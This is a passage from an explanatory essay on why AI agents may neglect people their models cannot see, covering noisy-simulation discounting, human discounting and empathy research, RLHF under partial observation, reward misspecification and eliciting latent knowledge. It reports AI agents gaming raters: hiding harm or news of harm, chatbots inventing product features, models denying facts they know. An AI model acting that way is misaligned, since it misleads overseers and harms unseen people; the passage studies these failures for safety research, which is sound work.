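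These tests also differ greatly from the factory case. The benchmarks mostly hide things for seconds, and they score people and mattresses on whether they look right but don't measure anyone's interests. They also hide only things the model has already been shown. LiveWorld's detector can register a monitor only for someone who has appeared in its own video, so the model would leave out people downstream whom the camera never passed, even with unlimited monitors.

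## When a coarse estimate becomes a lower weight

A video model that freezes a hidden mattress in effect predicts that nothing happens to it. If the factory agent's model treated the residents downstream the same way, it would predict that no cleaning cycle harms them. Most coarse estimates are less extreme, and imprecision alone doesn't push an estimate down. The third claim in the chain therefore needs a reason why a coarse model would consistently underestimate people's stakes, rather than underestimate some and overestimate others. Economists have worked out one such reason in order to explain why people neglect the future.

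### Noisy simulation and a prior

*Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) studies a perfectly patient agent, which values a gain next year as much as the same gain today. It has to simulate future events to estimate their value, and its simulations are noisy. Gabaix and Laibson compare the agent to a driver who sees a pothole in the distance, judges it to be small and hits it. The driver's mistake was about the pothole's size, and it doesn't show that the driver cared less about damage a few moments away.

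Suppose the agent wants to estimate a harm $h$. Before it simulates anything, it has a prior: harms of this kind have a mean of $\mu$ and a variance of $\sigma^2$. Its simulation then returns a signal $s = h + \varepsilon$, where the error $\varepsilon$ averages zero and has variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. With bell-shaped distributions, Bayes' rule weights the prior and the signal by their precision, which is one divided by the variance:

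$$\hat{h} = \frac{\mu/\sigma^2 + s/\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{1/\sigma^2 + 1/\sigma_\varepsilon^2} = \mu + D\,(s - \mu), \qquad D = \frac{1}{1 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/\sigma^2}.$$

(This $D$ is a number between 0 and 1, not the distortion of the earlier formulas.) Since the signal equals $h$ on average, the average estimate is

$$\mu + D\,(h - \mu).$$

If the prior mean is zero, this is $Dh$. If $D$ is one fifth, the agent behaves on average like one that measures every harm perfectly and gives it a fifth of the weight. Gabaix and Laibson call this as-if discounting. They also prove that an observer who knew the true payoffs and fitted a standard discounting model to the agent's choices would recover $D$ as the agent's discount function, even though the agent doesn't discount anything.

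Time enters through the noise. Gabaix and Laibson assume that later events are harder to simulate, and in their main case the noise variance grows in proportion to the delay $t$. The formula then becomes

$$D(t) = \frac{1}{1 + \alpha t},$$

where $\alpha$ is the noise variance per period divided by the prior variance. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $D$ is 1/2 after 10 periods, 1/5 after 40 and 1/11 after 100. The curve is a hyperbola, which falls steeply at first and then flattens out. Discounting at a constant rate, the kind that designers usually build into AI agents, would appear only if the noise variance grew exponentially.

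### From delays to people

Gabaix and Laibson don't apply the formula to groups of people, but the algebra allows it because delay matters only through the noise. Each group $i$ can have its own noise variance and so its own $D_i$. If the residents are harder to simulate than the operators, their $D_i$ is lower. With a prior mean of zero, this affects a plan's score in the same way as giving the residents a moral weight of $D_i$.

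A coarse estimate becomes a lower weight only if the agent also corrects for its own noise. An agent that used each simulation's result uncorrected would make larger errors, but they would average out to zero for any given harm. A neural network trained to minimise squared error tends to learn the correction without being programmed to, because the Bayesian estimate has the least squared error.

One way a compute limit can lower $D$ is by allowing fewer simulations. Gabaix and Laibson note that averaging $n$ simulations divides the noise variance by $n$. Suppose the harm to the residents has a prior variance of 16 and one simulation of the river has a noise variance of 64. One run then gives $D = 0.2$, four runs give 0.5 and sixteen give 0.8. These values assume that the runs make independent errors. The errors of the five predictors in Kwon and colleagues' simulated car were not independent,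 since all five lost the obstacle together.

Limited memory has a similar effect. In the two-bit factory, $D$ is seven eighths for the operators, one half for the night staff and zero for the residents. With prior means of zero, the agent would on average act as though it gave the night staff half weight and the residents none.

The agent can also leave out parts of a harm. In a second model by Gabaix and Laibson, an outcome is the sum of $N$ independent parts, each averaging zero, and the agent simulates only $n$ of them, so $D = n/N$. Suppose the residents' loss of 8 has eight parts, such as illness, lost fishing and the cost of bottled water. An agent that simulates two of them will on average estimate the loss at 2.

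Gabaix and Laibson then limit the number of steps the agent can take, with each part needing one step per period. With 40 steps, the agent can simulate all eight parts of something 5 periods away, four parts at 10 periods and two at 20. If each period is a link in the causal chain from tank to tap, a limit on running time leads directly to an as-if discount on distant people. This result assumes that the agent picks parts without favouring good or bad ones. Gabaix and Laibson mention that people may tend to overlook negative events, which would make them too optimistic, but they leave this out of the model.

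### The pull is towards the prior

The prior mean determines whether the estimate is too high or too low. Suppose $D = 0.2$ and an agent can prevent a harm by spending 3, perhaps on an extra rinse. It does so only if it estimates the harm at more than 3.

| Prior mean | True harm | Average estimate | How often the agent pays | Accurate agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 27% | Pays |
| 4 | 10 | 5.2 | 92% | Pays |
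| 4 | 1 | 3.4 | 60% | Doesn't pay |

In the first case, an agent with the average estimate does nothing, and the residents suffer a harm of 10 that would have cost 3 to prevent. Noise lifts the estimate above 3 about a quarter of the time. In the second case, the estimate is still about half the true harm, but high enough for the agent to act. In the third, the agent overestimates a small harm and usually spends 3 to prevent a loss of 1. The percentages use the variances of 16 and 64 from above.

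Gabaix and Laibson call this last pattern anti-discounting. It occurs when the true value lies between zero and the prior mean, so poorer simulation makes the event seem bigger. However, a nonzero prior can still be too low. In their worked pothole example, hitting the pothole causes a loss of 4, swerving causes a loss of 2, and hitting an average pothole causes a loss of 1. With $D = 0.1$, drivers estimate the loss from hitting the pothole at 1.3 on average, so they stay on course.

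For a group whose true harm averages $m$, the average error is $(1-D)(\mu - m)$, which is negative only if the prior mean $\mu$ is below $m$. If the prior is right, the agent underestimates large harms and overestimates small ones, but its errors average to zero, so this would not count as a systematic discount as defined at the start.

But decisions can neglect people even when estimates are right on average. Suppose the prior is correct, with a variance of 16, and the agent faces many different harms and benefits to the residents. It can prevent any of them by giving up 3 units. The table shows how often it does so.

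| Prior mean | Accurate agent | Agent with $D = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 5% |
| 4 | 60% | 71% |

With a prior mean of zero, the agent protects the residents about a fifth as often as an accurate agent would, because its estimates rarely move far enough from zero to justify protecting them. With a prior mean of 4, it protects them more often than it should. So if harms worth preventing are unusual, the fourth claim in the chain can be true without the third.

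Gabaix and Laibson give three reasons to expect priors near zero. Good and bad events are both common, so they roughly cancel. Pleasant events have opportunity costs, which reduce their net value. And people may judge an event against what they expected, which makes the average surprise zero by construction. The first reason applies best to an AI agent. Most actions have almost no effect on most distant people, so a prior based on all actions would be close to zero and roughly right. It would be badly wrong for the few actions that release solvent into a river. An agent with a separate prior for chemical releases would avoid this error, but it would need a model detailed enough to treat such releases as a separate kind of action.

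The agent might also estimate how people it can't see are affected from how people it can see are affected. In another version of Gabaix and Laibson's model, someone predicts how much they will enjoy a thing later partly from how much they enjoy it now. This is sensible if the two are closely related, but leads to errors if the person overestimates how closely. In the factory, the operators lose 1 from a fast cycle and the residents lose 8. If the agent used the operators' loss as its starting point for the residents', its prior would be too low and it would systematically discount the residents.

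### Averages that hide differences

Storing only a group's average can bias an estimate even without noise or a prior. Suppose one person has resources of 0 and another has 100, and each person's welfare is the square root of their resources. Their welfare levels are 0 and 10, so the mean is 5. A model that stores only their average resources, 50, estimates their mean welfare as $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7.07.

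When extra resources help the poor more than the rich, calculating welfare from a group's average resources always overestimates the group's average welfare, unless everyone has the same amount (Jensen's inequality). If the factory's model tracks each operator separately but stores one average for the town, the town will seem better off relative to the operators than it really is.

The effect on a decision depends on who gains or loses. Giving 20 to the person with nothing raises total welfare by 4.47, while giving it to the person with 100 raises it by 0.95. The averaged model puts both gains at 1.35, so it undervalues help for the worse-off person by 70% and overvalues help for the better-off person by about 40%. If a plan moved 50 from the better-off person to the worse-off one, total welfare would rise from 10 to 14.1, but the model would show no change.

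A model that uses the average dose can underestimate or overestimate poisoning, because many substances do little harm below some dose. Suppose solvent makes a household ill above a dose of 5, and 10 of the town's 100 households drink from wells that give them a dose of 10, while the rest get none. The average dose is 1, so the model predicts no illness. If 60 households used the wells, the average would be 6 and the model would predict that all 100 fall ill.

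The employer in Fryer and Jackson's model also stored averages, but overestimates and underestimates of skill cancelled because the example measured skill itself. Averaging leads to a bias only when the quantity that matters is a curved function of the quantity being averaged. A modeller can fix part of the problem without using more memory by storing the town's average welfare (5 in the first example) instead of its average resources. To predict how a plan would change average welfare, the model would still need information about who the plan affects.

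### Human discounting and complexity

People also have limited time and mental capacity, and psychologists and economists have measured their discounting for decades. If noisy simulation is a major cause of that discounting, people should discount less when they have experience or time to think, and more when they are distracted. True impatience shouldn't change in this way. Gabaix and Laibson cite a study of monkeys that discounted rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task but discounted very little when the same delays were part of a foraging task.

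In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) asked 500 people what a payment such as \$50 in 12 months was worth to them now. The same people also valued \$50 "shrunk" 12 times by 4% each time, with the result paid immediately. This second task needs similar arithmetic but involves no waiting, and it has a correct answer, \$30.64.

People usually apply a high yearly discount rate to short delays and a lower one to long delays. In this experiment, the implied yearly rate fell by 5.6 percentage points for each additional year of delay. In the shrinking task, which involved no delay, it fell by 4.8 points, or 86% as much. People's answers in the two tasks were also correlated (0.34), which suggests a shared cause.

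In a second experiment, 645 people also rated how sure they were of their valuations and answered some questions twice. Among answers that were both certain and consistent, the discount rate fell only a tenth as much as among the rest. The results were similar with 500 people who could win real food-delivery vouchers. Enke and colleagues then made the problem harder for another 302 people by writing the amounts or dates as arithmetic expressions and limiting them to 25 seconds per screen. Average uncertainty rose from 21.7% to 35.2%, and the pattern became stronger.

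This is good evidence that errors in a difficult calculation can look like a preference about time. But the errors did not always make distant payments seem less valuable. People were not sensitive enough to the number of times a payment had shrunk, so they undervalued payments that had shrunk a few times and overvalued those that had shrunk many times.

Enke and Graeber (2022), in *Noisy Cognition and Intertemporal Choice*, explain this as a pull towards a default answer. Uncertain people in their experiments were less patient than others over short delays and more patient over very long ones. In the earlier experiments they review, reducing people's mental resources typically had both effects, so distraction doesn't simply make people care less about the future. Uncertain people were also twice as likely to revise a decision to follow professional economists' advice, as one would expect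 if they suspected a mistake.

These results support the idea that noise pulls estimates towards a default, but not that the default is zero. They also fit Gabaix and Laibson's model only loosely, since noise that grows with time can't explain errors in a task with no delay. Some impatience also seems to be real, because people were slightly more impatient about a delay that started now than about an equally long one that started later, and this difference was unrelated to their uncertainty.

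### Thinking harder when more is at stake

A sensible agent with limited resources would simulate important outcomes more carefully. Gershman and Bhui (2020), in *Rationally inattentive intertemporal choice*, add this to Gabaix and Laibson's model using rate-distortion theory. They assume that people devote more bits to larger rewards and fewer to distant ones, and derive a discount parameter of

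$$\alpha = \frac{1}{\beta\,|r|},$$

where $r$ is the size of the reward and $\beta$ measures how strongly effort responds to it. Doubling the reward halves the parameter, so people should be more patient about large sums. Many earlier studies had found that they are. The model adds a prediction that choices about large sums should also be less erratic.

Gershman and Bhui tested this on existing data and one new experiment. In the first data set, 1,382 people stated what payment in a month they would value as much as an immediate sum of between \$20 and \$2,000. Their discount rates were lower and varied less for the larger sums. Asking people to justify their answers in writing also made them more patient, mainly about small sums, perhaps because they were already thinking hard about large ones. In the second data set, of 1,284 Mexican students, the model fitted choices better than several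 standard alternatives. In the new experiment, with 221 people, one of those alternatives fitted best, but reward size still had the predicted effects.

All these choices were hypothetical and, more importantly for the residents' case, involved gains. Gershman and Bhui point out that earlier research found the opposite effect of size for losses, possibly because people dread them, and that their model can't explain this. The factory's effects on the residents are losses, so the human evidence is weakest for the kind of outcome the analogy depends on.

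The factory agent also starts with less information than the participants, who saw "\$2,000" before they decided how hard to think. It has to estimate the residents' stakes before it knows whether they deserve a careful simulation. If a quick first estimate is close to zero, the agent may never run the careful one. A designer could reduce this risk by allocating computation according to how large a harm could be rather than its expected size.

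### Social distance

People also give up less for others who are less close to them. In *Social Discounting* (2006), Jones and Rachlin had participants choose how much money to forgo so that someone else would receive \$75. The amount fell as social distance increased, along a hyperbola like the one for delays. A later experiment, in *real and hypothetical rewards in selfcontrol and social discounting*, found a similar curve and no significant difference between real and hypothetical money.

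The effect of larger sums is evidence against blaming noise for both delay and social discounting, despite their similar shape. In *Social discounting and delay discounting*, Rachlin and Jones (2008) found that people discounted larger delayed rewards less but discounted larger gifts to others more. If people gave less to strangers because they couldn't simulate a stranger's benefit accurately, higher stakes should have led them to think harder and discount less. Participants also knew exactly how much money the stranger would get. More likely, they cared less about strangers, or generosity with large sums cost them more than they were willing to pay.

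*Future altruism* reports two experiments in which people discounted others less when both their own reward and the other person's were delayed. The paper had predicted this from the idea that time and social relationships are both forms of psychological distance, but the noise formula predicts it too. Suppose people know their own immediate benefit exactly, while the noise variance for a stranger's benefit is four times the prior variance. $D$ is then 1 for themselves and 0.2 for the stranger. If a delay adds noise variance of four times the prior variance to both, these values fall to 0.2 and 0.11, so the stranger's benefit counts for more than half as much as their own, up from a fifth. The experiments therefore can't distinguish between the two explanations.

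### Empathy and effort

People may also avoid thinking about others because it takes effort. In *Empathy Is Hard Work* (2019), Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues gave 1,204 people in 11 studies repeated choices between two decks of cards. In a typical version, choosing one deck meant sharing the feelings of a person in a photograph and writing about those feelings, while choosing the other meant describing the person's appearance. Neither required them to help anyone. On average, people chose the empathy deck 35.5% of the time, and the odds of choosing it fell by about 2% with each round.

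Participants avoided empathy with happy faces as much as with sad or angry ones, so they weren't only trying to avoid distress. They also rated empathy as more effortful than describing, and those who saw a larger difference in effort chose empathy less often (a correlation of −0.23). How good people thought they were at empathy predicted their choices more strongly (0.39). In two of the studies, Cameron and colleagues gave people feedback based on their experimental group, not their performance. Those told they were good at empathy chose it 48% and 51% of the time, compared with 22% and 33% for those told they were worse at it than at describing.

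Moche, Noryd and colleagues (2025), in *To empathize with a group or an individual?*, repeated the test in a preregistered study of 296 people. Participants chose empathy 34% of the time for a single person, close to the original result, but 53% of the time for groups, even though they rated empathizing with a group as more effortful than describing it. Moche and colleagues take this as a sign that effort isn't the only cause. However, describing a group was also much harder than describing one person, so empathy added only 0.16 points of effort on a five-point scale for groups, compared with 0.82 for individuals. The relative effort of empathy may therefore still explain much of the difference in choices.

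Two studies of people with brain damage found less support for effort as a cause. In *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* (2026), effort ratings did not correlate significantly with choosing empathy, whether the task was to share feelings (0.17) or to understand them (−0.10). In *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage* (2026), the 24 healthy people included for comparison rated sharing feelings as clearly harder than describing, but those ratings had a correlation of only −0.09 with their choices. A correlation as weak as the original −0.23 would be easy to miss in groups this small, although the first study's margin of error for sharing feelings was narrow enough to exclude it.

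People tend to avoid simulating a stranger's feelings, and their belief that they would do it badly probably explains this better than effort alone. A planning agent would do the equivalent if it skipped simulations that it expected to be inaccurate. The residents would then be worse off both because the simulation is noisy and because the agent runs it less often. The experiments don't test whether avoidance harms the people who go unsimulated, since nobody in the photographs stood to gain or lose from the participants' choice.

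### Error and partiality

Some of this behaviour may be deliberate. Many people think they should do more for their children, friends or neighbours than for strangers. Some moral philosophers agree, arguing that relationships create special obligations or that a life without personal loyalties would be a poor one. Others reply that distance alone can't make suffering matter less. *Empathy at the Gates*, a review of empathy's role in moral decisions, says that people accept the burdens of empathy more readily for their relatives, which could reflect loyalty as much as limited resources.

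Whichever side is right, partiality concerns the weight $w_i$ that someone gives to a person's loss, while the errors above concern the estimate $\hat{h}_i$ of that loss. Even a partial agent needs accurate estimates. Suppose a parent gives a child four times the weight of a stranger and can protect only one of them. The child stands to lose 2 and the stranger 10. By the parent's own standard, these losses count as 8 and 10, so the parent should protect the stranger. If noise leads the parent to estimate the stranger's loss at 2, the comparison becomes 8 against 2, and the parent protects the child instead.

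Arguments for partiality also don't easily justify giving more weight to the people an agent observes more. The operators are close to the factory agent only in that it has more data about them. Their employer might owe them special care because they work there, but it would owe the same to the night staff, whom the agent sees once a week. Many people who favour their family when giving help would also deny that this entitles them to poison strangers.

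An agent's willingness to pay for information can help to distinguish a coarse estimate from a lower weight. The earlier agent, with a prior mean of zero, $D = 0.2$ and an estimated harm of 2, won't pay 3 to prevent the harm. But it knows that the true figure might be much higher, so it would pay up to about 1 for a water test that revealed the exact harm before it decided. An agent that already knew the harm was 10 and gave it a fifth of the weight would pay nothing for the test.

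The two causes can be harder to separate when the agent decides how much to find out, because an agent that gives strangers less weight also has less reason to learn about them. In rate-distortion terms, a lower weight reduces a group's effective variance, so the agent allocates fewer bits to it. If the residents had a weight of 1/4 and a $D$ of 1/4, with a prior mean of zero, the agent would act as though they mattered a sixteenth as much. Better information would raise this only to a quarter, and the rest of the gap would come from the agent's values.

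## Learning values from people who see only part of the outcome

In the examples so far, the developers wrote the reward themselves, so the residents counted only if somebody remembered to include them. Many developers now learn the reward from people's judgements instead. Most people would object to a poisoned well, so a reward learned this way could count the residents without anyone having to list them, though people can judge only the effects they know about.

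### Learning a reward from comparisons

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A rater looks at two results, such as two answers from a chatbot or two weeks of factory operation, and picks the better one. A program fits a reward model to many such choices, and the model predicts how highly raters would value any result. The developers then train the system to score well on the reward model.

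To get numbers out of choices, the program assumes that raters pick the better result more reliably when the difference is larger:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(G(A) - G(B))}}.$$

$G$ is the return, or total reward, of a result, and $\beta$ measures how consistent the rater is. With $\beta = 1$, a rater picks the better of two results about 73% of the time if their returns differ by 1, and about 98% of the time if they differ by 4. The program uses the raters' choices to infer the returns, so if raters choose A over B 73% of the time, it infers that A's return is higher by 1. If raters see everything, enough comparisons determine every return up to a constant, and adding the same constant to every return doesn't change which plan is best.

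Suppose the factory has two plans. Plan A brings a visible gain of 3 and a harm of 5 to the residents that the rater can't see. Plan B brings a visible gain of 2 and harms nobody. The true values are −2 and 2. A rater who assumes that nothing changed for the residents compares 3 with 2 and picks plan A 73% of the time. With full information, the same rater would pick it 2% of the time. The program infers that plan A is better by 1, when it is worse by 4. More ratings of the same kind reduce the program's uncertainty without correcting the error.

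Being equally suspicious of both plans wouldn't change the rater's choice. If the rater thinks each plan has a 50% chance of harming the residents by 5, both scores fall by 2.5 and plan A still scores 1 higher. The rater prefers plan B only if they think plan A's chance of doing the harm is more than 20 percentage points higher than plan B's.

### The atrocity outside the pictures and the people one never meets

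This gap is the main subject of *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth's essay on agents that can value people they have never thought about. People care about the actual state of the world, including parts they can't see, but an AI that learns from their judgements has access only to their estimate of that state.

In Wentworth's first case, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world has a genocide in an obscure country. If none of the pictures show it, the person ranks that world about the same as one without the genocide. If a few pictures do show mass graves, they are probably pictures of news broadcasts. The person then ranks the world low, and the AI may conclude that the news coverage was the problem. That would give it a reason to keep killings out of the news, which is worse than ignoring the killings. Similarly, if raters mark the factory down whenever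 a newspaper reports on sick residents, the agent can raise its score either by releasing less solvent or by preventing the reports.

His second case is the happiness of people he will never meet. He cares about it, but nothing he does affects them, so an observer who studied all his choices couldn't distinguish him from someone who was indifferent. The algebra is simple. If every comparison leaves the residents with the same harm $h$, then their weight $w$ cancels:

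$$(3 - wh) - (2 - wh) = 1.$$

Any weight, including zero, fits the data equally well. Hypothetical questions could help, because people can say what they would want for strangers they will never affect. The training data of language models also includes a lot of text in which people say such things.

Giving raters more time helps only if the problem is limited processing. With another day, a rater might find the water test on page 900 of the factory's log, but no amount of reading will help if nobody tested the water. Wentworth adds that some facts are hard to establish from any ordinary data, such as whether a smiling person is happy. He also considers asking people to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures of the results. But they would then have to predict every effect of each action, which takes more processing power and a better model of the world than anyone has.

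### What RLHF learns from partial observations

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out the consequences mathematically. In their model, the true course of events is $s$, the rater sees only $O(s)$, and the rater's belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$ gives a probability to each course of events that might lie behind it. Raters choose by the formula above, but use the return they expect given this belief. A program that treats them as though they saw everything then learns

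$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s').$$

Even with infinitely many comparisons, the best policy by this measure is the one whose results look best to the raters. The derivation assumes that the same events always produce the same observations and that raters don't know which policy the AI is following. A perfectly rational rater who knew both the policy and how the world works could predict the policy's effects without seeing them, and the error would disappear.

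Lang and colleagues define two ways in which the learned policy can go wrong compared with the truly best one.

- Deceptive inflation: raters overestimate the policy's results by more, and the policy looks better to them.
- Overjustification: raters underestimate its results by less, but the results are really worse.

They prove that whenever RLHF ranks a policy that isn't truly optimal above one that is, the higher-ranked policy must show at least one of these faults. Plan A is a case of deceptive inflation, because the rater overestimates its value by 5 and doesn't overestimate plan B's. The definition doesn't require any intention to deceive.

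In an example of overjustification, a suspicious rater expects any cleaning cycle without a water test to cause the residents a loss of 4. The rater therefore values plan A at −1 and plan B at −2. Adding a daily water test to plan B lowers its value by 1 but proves that the water is clean, so the rater correctly values this version at 1. The agent learns to run plan B with the test, although plan B alone is worth 2.

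Deceptive inflation leaves the residents with solvent in their water, while overjustification keeps them safe but wastes the factory's money, so the theorem doesn't predict a systematic discount on unseen people. The direction of the error depends on what the rater assumes about what they can't see, just as it depends on the prior in Gabaix and Laibson's model. A rater who has never heard of the residents will probably assume that nothing happened to them, so raters are likely to miss harm more often than they wrongly suspect it.

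### When the true reward can be recovered

A better program could allow for what the rater believed. Lang and colleagues prove that a return function $\tilde{G}$ fits all the rater's choices exactly when

$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c,$$

where $c$ is a constant and $G'$ is any change to the returns that averages to zero under every belief the rater forms, and that some reward function could produce. They call the set of all such changes the ambiguity. If the only such change is zero, the choices reveal the true return. Small mistakes about the rater's beliefs then cause only small mistakes in the inferred return.

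Lang and colleagues tested this on a simulated agent that installs software while the rater reads only the log. The agent can suppress error messages or fill the log with unnecessary detail. Standard RLHF led to the wrong behaviour in all four settings. A program that knew the simulated rater's beliefs found the best behaviour in three of them, though they attributed one of the three to luck because some ambiguity remained.

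Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe each outcome by a few features that people care about, because nobody could write down a real person's beliefs about every possible course of events. Their approach also covers raters who see everything but can't understand it, such as someone who reads a whole mathematical proof and can't tell whether it is correct. The true return can be recovered if every outcome's real features are a weighted sum of the features that raters believed they saw in the examples they rated.

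In the factory, the features are the gain and the harm to residents. The rater believes that plan A is (3, 0) and plan B is (2, 0). Plan A is really (3, 5), and no combination of the two believed pairs has anything but zero in second place. Now add an old case from another factory with a gain of 2, in which the rater knows that residents suffered a harm of 5. The rater values this case at −3. Plan A's real features equal half of plan B's plus the old case's:

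$$(3, 5) = \tfrac{1}{2}(2, 0) + (2, 5), \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(2) + (-3) = -2.$$

The program recovers plan A's true value, even though the rater misjudges the plan. This is encouraging for distant people, because raters don't need to see every victim. They only need to have judged the same kind of harm somewhere. The program also has to know that plan A poisons the water and that the rater missed this. Lang and Forré suggest that large general-purpose models could supply this knowledge, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test the idea.

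### Optimising a reward that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when a reward that covers most of what people value can still cause harm. In its model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world, the reward includes only some of them, and all the attributes compete for limited resources. If the agent's optimisation converges, every attribute left out of the reward ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the agent could lower that attribute a little further and use the freed resources to raise one that earns reward.

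Their example is a system that recommends content. People value the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. None of the four can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose they start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the reward counts only the first two. As the system shifts resources toward those two, the total rises to 20, when all four equal 5, and then falls to about 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero.

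The size of the loss depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any incomplete reward eventually pushes total utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Their proof also assumes that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. This typically holds when each attribute brings less benefit, or becomes harder to increase, as there is more of it.

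The residents fit this model if protecting them uses money that could go to production. But some unseen people benefit or suffer along with people the reward includes. If the factory switched to a safer solvent to protect its operators, the residents would benefit too. The model's assumption that the agent can always trade one attribute for another excludes such cases.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to stop the agent from changing attributes the reward omits, which requires some way to measure side effects. The other is to keep revising the reward so that it includes whatever matters most at the moment. This can guarantee improvement if the agent works slowly and wastes nothing. However, in their model, the person who revises the reward can see every attribute, including those the reward omits.

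Later work found that a reward can fail badly even when it omits little. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which even a small reward for a means to a goal makes it optimal to stay with the means and never pursue the goal. Raters who see the factory's filters but not the river might create this problem by rewarding the agent for installing filters.

### Showing raters what happens later

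Some harms are invisible to raters only because they haven't happened yet. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers. Under ordinary RLHF, simulated shoppers gave ratings right after the conversation, and the chatbots learned to claim features that the products lacked. In the alternative method, a language model simulated what happened after the purchase before the shoppers gave their ratings.

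Liang and colleagues compared the two kinds of chatbot in a study with 200 people.

| Measure | Rated straight away | Rated after simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The column headings refer to how the chatbots were trained. People liked both about equally at first, so their immediate ratings would not have shown the difference.

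The study defined true utility as whether the shopper got a suitable product at a good price, so it doesn't test harms to anyone else. But the method could in principle cover them. A simulation of the next ten years could show the factory's raters what happens to the town, if the world model behind it includes the town. Liang and colleagues point out that even an inaccurate simulation has an advantage, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper, so the chatbot gains nothing by misleading the shopper.

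### Asking a model about events off screen

Another approach is to ask the AI what the raters missed. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the AI picks the sequence whose forecast people like best. If one sequence lets a thief put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, its forecast looks perfect. But to forecast that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to add a "reporter" that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They ask about off-screen events because the model may already contain the missing information, and because people who relied on extra cameras could have to keep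 adding more as the AI searched for ways around them.

The reporter is hard to train because developers can only check its answers to questions they can answer themselves. Two very different reporters would pass this check: a direct translator, which reports what the predictor represents, and a human simulator, which reports what a person watching the video would believe. They give the same answers whenever the person is right, but the human simulator gives wrong answers when the person is mistaken, which is when developers need the reporter's help.

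It is harder to get information about the residents from a predictor than information about the diamond. The predictor in the diamond case needs to represent the tampering because the tampering changes the video. But if the rinse water never affects the factory's dashboard, a predictor trained only on the dashboard can ignore the river, and even an honest reporter would then have no information about the river to report.

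Christiano and colleagues considered penalising the reporter for the computation it uses. A human simulator has to work through everything a person would infer from the video, while a direct translator can look up answers that the predictor has already calculated. The penalty might therefore favour honesty. They object that simulating a person takes a fixed amount of computation, while translation may take more as the predictor grows. If the predictor has ten trillion internal variables, finding and combining the relevant ones could take more computation than imitating the person.

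One reply is that nobody can draw every possible inference from a video, so a human simulator could always improve its answers with more computation, while a translator can reuse the predictor's work. But this helps only if the training questions are difficult enough for the extra computation to matter. Christiano and colleagues left the question open, but thought this idea more promising than the others they had considered until then.

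They also tried penalizing the reporter for relying on more of the predictor's calculations, so that it would answer as early as possible. This fails if it takes less computation to predict what people will believe than what is true. For example, if a thief disables the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond, the predictor can work out that people will believe the diamond is safe before it works out whether it is. The problem looks worse for the residents. The predictor can work out that the rater will see nothing wrong as soon as the solvent goes down the drain, but it needs a long simulation to find out whether the solvent reaches the wells. When the people affected are at the end of a long causal chain, a penalty on computation could therefore select a reporter that describes what the rater will believe instead of what will happen to them.

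*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that training can't guarantee an honest agent if the feedback depends only on the agent's behaviour, even if all the feedback is correct. An agent that predicts what evaluators will accept may behave just like an honest one throughout training. The theorem doesn't show that dishonest agents are likely, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine a model's internal workings.

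Researchers have had some success getting models to use or reveal information they have learned. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to act on a fact, such as the user's sex, while denying that they knew it. They exposed the fact most effectively by writing the beginning of the model's reply and letting the model continue.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, told a model during training how unreliable its feedback was. The model checked simple sums and was rewarded for agreeing with users who were wrong. Each problem carried a label describing how easily the evaluator could be swayed. When the researchers gave the model a label for an evaluator who couldn't be swayed, it accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. The method failed in three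 of nine training runs. In the factory case, developers might label ratings as coming from people who couldn't see the river, then ask for the behaviour that a fully informed rater would approve. This would be much harder than checking sums, because the model would need information about what happened in the river.

### The same ratings with unlimited computation

The error comes from what the raters could see, so an agent with unlimited computing power would learn the same wrong reward from the same ratings and still choose plan A. Friedl and colleagues assume that every agent makes the best possible use of its world model, so a shortage of computation can't explain the failure they find either.

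More computation can make the outcome worse. In the content example, an agent too weak to finish optimising might stop near the peak of 20, while a stronger one would keep optimising and end at 14.1.

Compute limits matter once developers try to correct for the raters' ignorance. The table compares an agent that can predict the poisoning with one whose world model doesn't extend past the factory's drain.

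| Source of the reward | Agent that predicts the poisoning | Agent whose model stops at the drain |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of A and B, taken at face value | Plan A | Plan A |
| The same ratings, allowing for what the rater couldn't see | Depends on the weight it assumes for residents | Plan A |
| Those ratings plus the old case from another factory | Plan B | Plan A |
| Ratings given after a simulation of the outcome | Plan B | Plan A |

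In the second row, the better-informed agent switches to plan B if it gives harm to the residents more than a fifth of its true weight. As with the merged factory model, even the correct weight doesn't change the other agent's choice, because that agent predicts no harm from either plan.

The last row could also mislead the raters. A careful rater might have wondered about the river before seeing the simulation. But if the agent's model leaves out the river, the simulation shows nobody getting ill for ten years, and the rater may approve plan A with more confidence than before.

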